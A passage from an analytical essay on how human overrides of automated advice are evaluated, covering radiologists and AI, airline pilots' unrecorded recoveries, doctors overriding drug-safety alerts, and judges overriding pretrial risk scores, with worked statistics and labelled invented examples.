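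| Rescue from a danger that nobody noticed | Nothing went wrong | Little or no credit |
| Reckless override that luck saved | It ended well | About the same rating as a sound decision |
| Reasonable override that did visible harm | The machine was right | Blame, as if the harm had been obvious |

The last prediction has the most direct support. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest. Each participant saw one of five versions with different information about AI. Penn State reports that participants were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had agreed with the wrong reading than when it had disagreed. They therefore judged a harmful override more harshly than an error shared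 by the radiologist and the AI.

Some of that extra blame is fair. The radiologist had the AI's correct warning at the time, so ignoring it may have been a bad decision whatever the result. How bad depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that, in one of the two cases, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist. The figure was 73.1% among those who also learned what share of the AI's findings were false.

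A follow-up experiment with 282 people, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected blame. AJMC (2026) reported that 52.9% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after the AI, nearly the same share as in scenarios with no AI. Forming an opinion first may protect doctors from extra blame. Writing that opinion down would also record the doctor's initial answer, which most override records lack.

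Another mock-juror experiment suggests that people get little protection from liability for overruling an AI, even when they follow normal practice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes the experiment, by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, in which every decision harmed the patient. Physicians who followed AI advice to give standard care had a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. But physicians who rejected AI advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar benefit.

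It is less clear whether people object specifically to overruling a machine. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compared how people assign responsibility after someone follows or defies advice. Participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI when the decision-maker had followed advice to behave generously, with average scores of 37.5 and 35.0. The type of adviser made no detectable difference when the decision-maker had defied such advice.

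The radiology studies used only cases that ended badly, so they can't show how much credit a doctor would get for correctly overruling an AI. They also asked individuals for a verdict on a short written case, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. The direction of the bias probably carries over to real investigations, since NASA staff and risk specialists showed similar effects to students and the public, but the percentages probably don't. Even if real jurors react differently, a radiologist who expects them to react this way has a reason to accept doubtful AI findings, which would mean extra scans and worry for patients.

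## Airline pilots, whose failures are investigated and whose rescues mostly are not

The public heard about most of the nuclear overrides because someone dismissed an alarm and nothing terrible followed. Commercial aviation has the opposite bias. Investigators implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, but they seldom look at flights on which a pilot dealt with a fault and landed on time. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a report for NASA, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue that designers and safety managers therefore rely on a small and unrepresentative sample of what pilots do.

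They were partly responding to people who wanted to remove pilots. Uber, which was planning an air taxi service, had pointed to pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want "full autonomy as quickly as possible". But the accident record can't support this conclusion unless we also know how many accidents pilots prevent. Safety agencies have detailed codes for classifying errors but few for classifying recoveries. Pilots and controllers told the NASA team that their colleagues don't report recoveries because coping with routine disturbances is part of the job.

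Even a dramatic rescue can go almost unrecorded. In October 2018 Lion Air flight 43, a Boeing 737 MAX, flew with a faulty sensor that caused a false stall warning. The captain noticed that his display disagreed with the first officer's, flew the plane manually and reached his destination. On the aircraft's next flight, Lion Air 610, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of the same fault, and everyone on board died. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, a review for the US Transportation Department, note that flight 43 was serious enough to require its own investigation. Yet investigators documented it only in their report on flight 610. If mechanics had fixed the fault overnight, few people would have heard of flight 43.

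### The figure of 157,000

The best-known attempt to correct this bias is a thought experiment by Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. Between 2007 and 2016, commercial jets made 244 million departures worldwide and had 388 accidents, or one for about every 629,000 flights. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, there were about 310 such accidents. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of the flights that ended safely, they did so on about 48.8 million flights, or about 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

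*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) presents as a surprising statistic that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for each human error that contributed to an accident. The article, by the NASA team, appeared in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union.

The calculation amounts to multiplying the number of flights per accident by the ratio of the two percentages:

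629,000 × 0.20 / 0.80 ≈ 157,000

The result is therefore large mainly because accidents are rare. If better engines and weather forecasts halved the accident rate and the two percentages stayed the same, the result would double to about 314,000, even though pilots did nothing differently. The 80% matters less, since Holbrook's source gives a range of 70% to 80%, and using 70% raises the result to about 180,000.

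The 20% is more doubtful. A working group of regulators and industry derived it from audits in which trained observers watch crews on normal flights. Holbrook and colleagues describe it as the share of flights on which a malfunction required the crew to intervene. Chandra and colleagues describe it as the share on which malfunctions posed a threat to managing the flight path, which is a weaker claim. The working group also found that malfunctions were a factor in only 15% of the 26 accidents it studied. So malfunctions were apparently no more common in accidents than on normal flights, though being a factor in an accident is a stricter test than being present on a flight. Either most malfunctions are minor or pilots are very good at handling them, and we can't tell which from these percentages.

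### How many interventions prevented an accident?

Not all of these interventions were rescues. If all 48.8 million had prevented accidents, one flight in five would have crashed without them, which is implausible. The table uses invented figures for the share of interventions that prevented an accident, to show how the result changes with that share.

| Share of interventions that prevented an accident | Accidents prevented in ten years | Prevented per accident involving human error |
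|---|---|---|
| All | 48.8 million | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 0.16 |

The third row is the most useful way to read Holbrook's number. If one in every 157,000 interventions prevented an accident, pilots prevented as many accidents as their errors contributed to. I expect the true rate is much higher, but the calculation doesn't show that.

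Many of these interventions are not overrides either. A pilot who sees a low-pressure light, opens the checklist and switches off a pump is deferring to one automated system to deal with a fault in another. Not all of the 310 accidents involved harmful overrides. Investigators may implicate human error when a crew fails to cope with a broken machine, as on Lion Air 610, which would also have crashed without pilots.

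The comparison also depends on what would replace the pilot. Today's airliners would do badly without a crew because their designers assumed that one would handle whatever the automation could not. An aircraft designed to fly without pilots could automate some of this work. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer who monitored the engines, and computers essentially took over that task when airlines cut flight crews from three to two. Holbrook and colleagues accept that studying what pilots do could help engineers build machines that do the same.

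Some other errors in the calculation make it undercount rescues. It counts only malfunctions and leaves out the times pilots avoided a storm or noticed another aircraft in the way. It also counts each flight only once, however many problems the crew solved.

A narrower count would start with events that nearly always end in a crash if nobody acts. In a full stall, for example, the wings lose much of their lift. Training slides from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, list eight full stalls in US airline operations over seven years, and the crews recovered from all of them. The slides put the frequency at about one stall per 10 million flight hours, so pilots could fail to recover from only one stall in 100 if such failures are to stay at one per billion hours. Eight recoveries out of eight can't show that pilots are this good. By the method used for the missile warnings, that record is compatible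 with a failure rate of up to 31%. Some crews may also have caused the stall they recovered from, and a fair count would not credit pilots with a net benefit in those cases.

The objection to Uber is the only part of Holbrook's argument that holds up. If pilots handle most of what goes wrong, most of the remaining accidents will involve a pilot who failed to, so human error can account for a high share of accidents even if pilots prevent far more than they contribute to. This doesn't show that pilots are safer than a well-designed replacement.

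Counting failures per malfunction instead of per flight can also make pilots look worse. Chandra and colleagues cite a 1998 industry study, which found that engines had become much more reliable over 20 years, but accidents in which an engine malfunctioned and the crew responded inappropriately were as frequent per departure as before. So crews had apparently become more likely to respond inappropriately when an engine malfunctioned. One possible reason is that pilots no longer began their careers as flight engineers.

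### What pilots report themselves

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the largest American source on events short of an accident. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, it began in April 1976 in response to the crash of TWA flight 514. Reports are voluntary and confidential, and NASA runs the system as a neutral third party so that pilots don't have to send them to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

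Pilots also have a selfish reason to file reports. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* says the FAA may waive a penalty for someone who has reported an incident, because it regards a report as showing a "constructive attitude". This should give pilots who may have broken a rule more reason to report than pilots who calmly fixed a problem. *The Effect of Interruptions on Flight Crew Performance* warns that the reporter's motives and part in the incident affect the account.

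Chandra and colleagues searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for reports of equipment problems on commercial flights between April 2021 and July 2022. They found 456 records, dropped 128 with very short narratives, and went through the rest in random order until they had 20 suitable cases. Crews had trouble diagnosing the malfunction in about half of these. Most crews followed their checklists, which usually worked, but almost none could fix the fault in the air. Most diverted or turned back.

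In one case the crew saw the oil temperature rising during the climb. No alert had sounded, the checklist had no guidance, and they could not confirm the reading. They worried that the engine might fail or catch fire, so they shut it down and diverted. This may have been a rescue, or they may have shut down a healthy engine because of a faulty gauge. It is impossible to tell which from the narrative, or to calculate a success rate from these 20 reports. Chandra and colleagues warn that the frequency of events in ASRS may not match their frequency in normal flying.

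### Accidents that could have been worse

Accident reports contain much better evidence about single decisions. Chandra and colleagues reviewed five accidents that the FAA had chosen. Two were the 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, and everyone survived the other three.

The clearest override was on Qantas 32, an Airbus A380 flight in 2010. An engine failed violently and damaged many other systems. The crew spent 50 minutes working through computer messages and agreed to refuse an instruction to transfer fuel, which was right because a tank was damaged. On Qantas 72, in 2008, flight-control software acted on false sensor data and put the plane into two sudden descents. The captain never worked out why, but he flew manually using the first officer's displays and the standby instruments. US Airways 1549, which landed in the Hudson River in 2009, is more famous but is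 a poor example of a person overruling a machine, because both engines had lost thrust after hitting birds and no computer was recommending anything better.

The crew of Ethiopian 302 tried four times to engage the autopilot and did not complete the emergency procedures that regulators had issued after the Lion Air crash. American investigators thought the instructions were clear, but the Ethiopian investigators did not.

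Chandra and colleagues concluded that experience helped, since the crews in the three survivable accidents had more of it. Those crews were also probably all native English speakers, and the two Qantas crews had more time. Five accidents are too few to separate these explanations, and Chandra and colleagues call their observations "somewhat speculative". Hindsight may also have biased the reviewers, who knew who had survived when they described the experienced crews' decisions as well reasoned.

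In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (2023), a study for the FAA, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj analysed 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. They found that pilots recognised when a checklist did not fit the situation and invented solutions to problems nobody had foreseen. This is good evidence that pilots can do these things, but it does not show how often they succeed. Because every case was an accident, the sample also excludes crews that acted early enough to prevent all damage.

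### Measuring pilots in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can give the same failure to several crews and see what each does. NASA and the FAA ran such an experiment with 36 pilots from five airlines, who flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. Using six kinds of failure, the researchers compared a normal crew of two, a reduced crew in which one pilot was resting when the failure occurred, and a pilot flying alone.

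Etherington, Collins and colleagues (2017) analysed a failure of the airspeed readings in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*. This is a demanding test because pilots have to decide which instruments to disbelieve. According to *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, such failures can still confuse highly skilled pilots despite years of attention from the industry.

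In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues studied a large hydraulic leak shortly before the descent. The leak disconnected one autopilot but left a second one available. Crews flew six runs in each of three arrangements, and all 18 ended with a safe landing at Albuquerque.

Two-pilot crews started the correct checklist after 0.9 minutes on average, compared with about three minutes in the other two arrangements. For the reduced crews, most of the delay came from the experiment's rule that the resting pilot could not return for two minutes. Once crews had started the main checklist, they did not differ significantly in how long they took to finish it.

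Two solo pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode, and the plane dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other had permission to descend but had not meant to start yet. He was so busy with the checklist that the plane descended 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before he switched on the remaining autopilot.

Crews missed checklist items on three of the 12 runs with a pilot absent or resting and on none of the six with two pilots. This is weak evidence that two pilots do better, because if three such runs were scattered at random among the 18, there would be a 27% chance that none fell to the two-pilot crews.

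The experiment measures what a second pilot adds, but not how much safer the first one makes the aircraft, because it had no flights without a pilot. The pilots also faced sudden failures in a simulator, where they knew that researchers were watching.

### Evidence in the dispute over smaller crews

The simulator study was partly meant to identify technology that could eventually allow airliners to fly with one pilot. The pilots' union, ALPA, now uses it to argue against single-pilot flying, saying that the 2017 NASA/FAA study found an unacceptable safety risk in an emergency. The hydraulic results alone would not support such a strong conclusion, since all six solo pilots landed safely, but the experiment also included harder failures that left no autopilot. ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* emphasises that workload rose significantly for pilots flying alone. In the same series,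 ALPA accuses news media of cherry-picking a 2014 NASA study that was more favourable to smaller crews.

European regulators have looked at a more modest proposal, in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published in June 2025, which concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The burden of proof was on the proposal, so the study did not have to show that smaller crews would cause more accidents.

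That is a sensible rule for an industry with so few accidents. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, when one flight in 10 million ends in a fatal accident, a safety change can take up to six years to show up in accident figures. But the rule favours whatever airlines already do. In ALPA's *Pushing the Needle Forward to Improve Safety* (2025), the union's president went much further than the evidence, calling two well-rested pilots "the most important safety feature on any airliner".

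### Collecting the successes

NASA has started to look for successful interventions in existing records. In 2025 a team set out to search more than 250,000 ASRS narratives with a language model for moments when people anticipated a problem, monitored it, responded to it or learned from it. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior* (2025) describes the aim as understanding the positive actions that prevented something worse. The search could turn up thousands of cases, but only ones that somebody thought worth reporting.

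NASA also lists narratives by observers on normal flights as a possible next source. American Airlines has a programme of this kind, and its *Charting a New Approach* (2021) presents the second phase as a study of what goes well and why. Observers can record flights on which nothing went wrong, which would provide the missing denominator, but pilots may behave differently when watched.

Holbrook's team tried another method that doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. They took data from 1,000 flights, half of which were going too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down, and used an algorithm to find which conditions tended to come before the excess speed. They then looked for flights that had the same warning signs but didn't end up too fast, and examined what the pilots had done. On one, the crew had slowed the descent in time.

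This comes closer to finding rescues than counting malfunctions does, because it starts from an estimate of what was about to happen. But the estimate may be wrong, and flying too fast at 1,000 feet is much less serious than crashing. The researchers also did not rerun the flights on a computer without the pilot's action, as developers of self-driving cars do after a driver intervenes.

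## Doctors who override drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have much better records of prescription overrides than NASA has of pilot interventions, which it has to find by searching voluntary reports. This is because the software that raises a drug alert usually also logs the doctor's response, including routine overrides that nobody would remember a day later and cases where the doctor deferred to the alert.

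When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If the order breaks a rule in the database, the software interrupts the doctor with a warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy alerts at a 1,306-bed hospital in Alabama. Some appear because the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug ordered. Many more appear because the patient has a recorded allergy to a related drug, as when a doctor orders codeine for a patient with a morphine allergy. The doctor can cancel the order, or override the alert and pick a reason from a list.

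In practice, this reason code shows very little about what the doctor was thinking, even though the doctor enters it before anyone knows the outcome. The most common code in Alabama was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 43% of overrides, followed by "Chart Review: No action" at 29%. Physicians told the researchers that they often anticipate a false alarm and choose a meaningless reason, such as the default.

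The logs also have gaps. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) compared the override history of 65 alerts with the patients' charts and found only 88% agreement because some alerts were missing from the charts. A dangerous order that triggers no alert won't appear in an alert log.

### How reviewers score an override

Doctors override most drug-safety alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the available studies of drug-interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%. In Alabama, doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. To find out whether the doctors were right, researchers usually have pharmacists or physicians rate a sample of overrides as appropriate or inappropriate,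 using written criteria.

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied overrides at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Over three years, doctors there overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers considered about 60% of the overrides appropriate, but the figure varied widely with the type of alert. The study did not report how many patients came to harm.

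A 2018 study of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston did look for harm. It is one of 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), only five of which examined adverse drug events. The table compares the intensive care study's ratings with those for Nanji's inpatients.

| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides, hospital inpatients | Appropriate overrides, intensive care |
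|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% | 87.5% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% | 14.3% |

Prescribers in the intensive care units overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. The researchers selected 2,448 overrides of clinically important kinds, and two pharmacists rated 81.6% of them appropriate. Patients received the drug in 1,636 cases, and reviewers found 56 adverse events in those cases. The adverse event rate was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 after appropriate ones.

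This sixfold difference suggests that the pharmacists' ratings had some validity. But only four of the 56 events were definitely caused by the drug. The most common event was an abnormal heart tracing, which other studies might not have counted as an injury. One patient died after a cardiac arrest that was possibly related to an override.

The published rates also imply that most of the harm followed overrides the pharmacists had rated appropriate. The two rates average out to 56 events in 1,636 cases only if about 5% of the drugs that patients received followed an inappropriate override. About 13 events would then have followed inappropriate overrides, and about 43 would have followed appropriate ones. The pharmacists rated about 450 overrides inappropriate, so most of those drugs apparently never reached a patient, perhaps because somebody cancelled the order later.

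### Reviewers who agree with each other

Reviewers within a study tend to agree. Poly and colleagues found kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 means two people agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. But two reviewers who apply the same written criteria should agree even if the criteria are poor.

Results from different teams vary far more. In the review by Poly and colleagues, the share of appropriate interaction overrides ranged from 0% to 95%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found an inappropriate share ranging from 3.2% to over 90%. Some of this variation must reflect real differences between hospitals and drugs, but a reader can't tell how much is due to the teams' different criteria.

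Anyone who rates an override from the patient's chart may also see what happened next, which can cause hindsight and outcome bias. As precautions, the intensive-care researchers set the criteria in advance and had harm judged by people who did not know how the pharmacists had rated the override. They acknowledged that they may still have missed some of what the prescriber had considered.

An appropriate decision also may not be beneficial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an alert system at 16 Kenyan clinics. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a red alert when it detected a critical problem. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. The clinicians disregarded the advice in 23.2% of cases and followed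 only part of it in another 57.3%. The physicians judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

Those ratings were a poor guide to how many patients the rejected advice would have helped. They suggested that the clinicians had wasted a lot of good advice, yet treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the system and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The physicians who gave the ratings may still have been right about individual cases, because the trial could have missed a modest benefit and the clinicians did use some of the advice.

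### Bad alerts and careless doctors

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant alerts stop paying proper attention to any of them. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue, and that review used the number of alerts. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

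A high override rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since doctors should dismiss alerts that are wrong. Ray and colleagues suggest that fatigue is more likely if doctors override all kinds of alert at similar rates, whatever their relevance. Doctors at the Alabama hospital did this, overriding 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Whether the patient had taken the drug before also made almost no difference, although that should have been one of the best reasons to dismiss an allergy alert.

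But the alerts in Alabama were also bad. About 70% concerned a drug that the patient had already received, and 90% concerned a drug other than the one on the allergy list. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of them. That range may be too high, because a patient who has received a drug may not have tolerated it.

The hospital in Boston shows how much the software affects override figures. In 2015 it replaced its own system, which staff had refined over many years, with a commercial one, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Studies of its intensive care patients before and after the change found that the override rate for kidney alerts rose from 74% to 97%, and the share of those overrides that reviewers considered appropriate rose from 27% to 87.5%. The doctors probably did not become that much more careful. About half of the kidney overrides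 in the later study were of alerts about electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium, which the old system did not have and the researchers considered clinically insignificant.

Prescribers in the same units overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, possibly because these alerts were more specific to the patient. These alerts had by far the lowest override rate but the highest share of inappropriate overrides, with reviewers rating 18 of the 21 they examined as inappropriate.

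An emergency-department study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022), found that 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers chose the 20 drugs whose alerts doctors overrode most, so alerts in general were probably relevant more often.

Some doctors do ignore good alerts. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, close to the average that O'Sullivan and colleagues found for drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers checked 289 of these overrides and considered only 29.4% appropriate. By contrast, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) sampled overrides of interaction alerts from the 62 primary-care prescribers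 with the highest override rates, and reviewers considered 68.2% appropriate.

Better software could remove many of the useless alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that a commercial machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the older rule-based system, and that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant. If that means the share of relevant alerts was five times higher, the new system raised only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts. Some of the missing ones may have been repeats, but a hospital would need to check which errors the new system no longer caught, because a lower override rate would not reveal them.

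### When a tenth of the overrides cause most of the harm

Suppose doctors override 1,000 alerts and are right to override 900 of them. Suppose also that 1% of patients are harmed after a correct override and 30% after a wrong one. With these invented rates, 9 patients are harmed after correct overrides and 30 after wrong ones, so the wrong overrides make up 10% of all overrides but account for 77% of the harmed patients.

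In general, if w is the share of overrides that are wrong, and harm is r times as likely after a wrong override as after a correct one, the share of harm that follows wrong overrides is

wr / (wr + 1 − w)

If 10% of overrides are wrong, they account for most of the harm only if they are, on average, more than nine times as harmful as correct overrides. With the sixfold difference from the intensive care units, they would account for 40% of the harm.

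Harm can be even more concentrated in inappropriate overrides. EHRIntelligence reported on a study in which prescribers overrode all 42,195 alerts telling them to change a dose or avoid a drug. Reviewers considered 90.5% of the dose-change overrides and 76.5% of the drug-avoidance overrides appropriate. The researchers found five adverse drug events, four of which followed inappropriate overrides. Five events are too few for a reliable percentage, but the pattern resembles the invented example.

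An override doesn't always cause the harm that follows it, because some patients would do worse without the drug. The second row of this table gives invented figures for the harm that would have occurred if the doctors had heeded the alerts.

| | 900 correct overrides | 100 wrong overrides | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed after the override | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Patients harmed if doctors had heeded the alert | 27 | 5 | 32 |

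The correct overrides spare 18 patients and the wrong ones harm an extra 25. Although the doctors are right nine times out of ten, their patients would have been slightly better off if the doctors had heeded every alert. If heeding the alert had harmed 45 patients in the first group instead of 27, the total in the second row would be 50, and the overrides would have done more good than harm. In both cases, reviewers would report that 90% of the overrides were appropriate.

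Blocking every override of these alerts would reduce the number of harmed patients from 39 to 32, while blocking only the 100 wrong overrides would reduce it to 14. This difference is a strong reason to improve the alerts before taking away doctors' discretion, though it assumes that somebody can identify the wrong overrides in advance.

### Alerts that doctors heeded

Reviews of overrides leave out the harm that alerts prevent when doctors heed them. That harm has to be estimated, because a patient who never receives a drug can't react badly to it. In *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts*, Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) had an expert panel judge how likely each common interaction was to injure a patient. They estimated that alerts in an outpatient prescribing system had prevented 402 adverse events in 2006, including perhaps three deaths.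 The interquartile range was 133 to 846, so the experts disagreed widely. It took more than 300 alerts to prevent one event.

Studies that compare care with and without alerts don't require such guesses, but reviews of them have reached different results. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found no significant improvement in outcomes that matter to patients, across eight studies with 43,413 patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) covered more kinds of alert and found a benefit in seven of the ten studies that reported patient outcomes, though this count gives small and large studies equal weight.

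Following an alert can also do harm, especially when the software gives open-ended advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an AI system in 2024. The AI made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations, more than half, ended up in the clinician's final notes. In 118 cases, which may overlap with those 115, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was completely absent from the final version. A study that sampled only overrides would have missed all 67 harmful recommendations that clinicians accepted.

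## Judges who override pretrial risk scores

Courts, like hospitals, have trouble knowing what would have happened if they had decided differently. A defendant who stays in jail can't miss a court date, so court records almost never show when a judge was wrong to override a score that favored release. Researchers have had to find indirect ways to count these mistakes.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. In many places the judge receives a recommendation based on a formula such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation, which the judge can reject. An override is harsh if the judge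 detains someone recommended for release, and lenient if the judge releases someone recommended for detention.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that pretrial formulas score from 0.64 to 0.73 on the usual measure of accuracy. This means that if we pick one defendant who got into trouble and one who did not, the formula gives the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A well-informed judge should have plenty of room to improve on the formulas.

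### Mistakes that leave no trace

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with these invented results, where misconduct means missing court or getting arrested again.

| | Defendants | Known misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and formula both release | 700 | 105 |
| Judge releases, formula would detain | 100 | 30 |
| Judge detains, formula would release | 100 | Unknown |
| Judge and formula both detain | 100 | Unknown |

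The court can see that 30 lenient overrides went wrong, but it would see no mistakes among the 100 harsh ones even if all of those defendants would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble. Because of this problem, known as selective labels, a judge could avoid ever being proved wrong by overriding only towards detention.

Recommendations may affect how exposed to blame judges feel. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. One plausible consequence is blame, since a judge who followed the formula can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

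In the invented example, the judge released 800 people, of whom 135, or 16.9%, got into trouble. The formula would also have released 800 people, 700 whom the judge released and 100 whom the judge detained against its advice. Of the 700, 105 got into trouble. The formula's rate would therefore be 13.1% if none of the other 100 got into trouble after release, and 25.6% if all of them did. The judge did better than the formula only if more than 30 of those 100 would have got into trouble.

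The judge may have detained the 100 for a reason that the formula doesn't take into account, such as a threat against a witness. In that case, the 15% misconduct rate of the 700 people whom both would release is too low an estimate for the 100. Using that estimate would make the formula's overall rate 15%, and the judge would score worse than the formula.

The gap also makes formulas that are more lenient than the humans harder to test than stricter ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem while advising a company that made small loans. When the company's loan officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, repayment records showed who was right. When the officers had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

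### Sixty-two judges and one formula

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated the missing outcomes for a large mid-Atlantic city. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's formula gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing court. It recommended detention for everyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases.

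Judges released 54% of the defendants whom the formula would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released. In total, they overrode the formula in 18% of cases. In slightly more than half of these overrides, the judge detained the defendant, so the outcome is missing. Without a way to estimate the missing outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

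The researchers' solution was to compare judges who worked similar shifts. The court operated day and night, and defendants got whichever judge was on shift, so judges on comparable shifts saw a similar mix of defendants. The strictest judges released just over 70% of them, and the most lenient released more than 95%. Because the lenient judges released nearly everyone, their cases show how the kind of people whom strict judges jailed behave when released.

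The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate. They drew a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would have no missing outcomes, so the height of the line at that point estimates the misconduct rate if all defendants had been released. The estimate was 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point.

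They then repeated the exercise for only the defendants whose scores fell below a given cutoff, to estimate the misconduct rate if exactly those people had been released. At the cutoff the city used, the estimated rate was 13.8%. Doing this for many cutoffs produced a curve of estimated misconduct rates under the formula, for release rates from just under 70% to 100%.

Finally, they compared each judge with the point on the curve that had the same release rate. If M is the misconduct rate among the people a judge released, r is the share the judge released, and A(r) is the formula's misconduct rate when it releases that same share, the effect of the judge's discretion is

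M − A(r)

A positive number means the judge did worse than the formula. The release rates have to match because otherwise a strict judge could look skilful by releasing very few people. A judge who ranked defendants' risk the same way as the formula but preferred a stricter cutoff would score zero, however many overrides this caused.

Angelova and colleagues corrected for luck, which matters for judges with few cases, and estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the formula and 10% did better. Judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

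The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in this group may have made many good overrides and a larger number of bad ones. The figure is also more precise than the 69% from the comparison with chance. Its standard error is 6.1 points, which still leaves a large majority of judges below the formula. The standard error of the 69% is 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

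The averages show how judges could do worse than chance. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those got into trouble. If the rate for all defendants was 14.7%, the rate for the detained 17% must have been about 9%:

0.83 × 15.9% + 0.17 × 9% ≈ 14.7%

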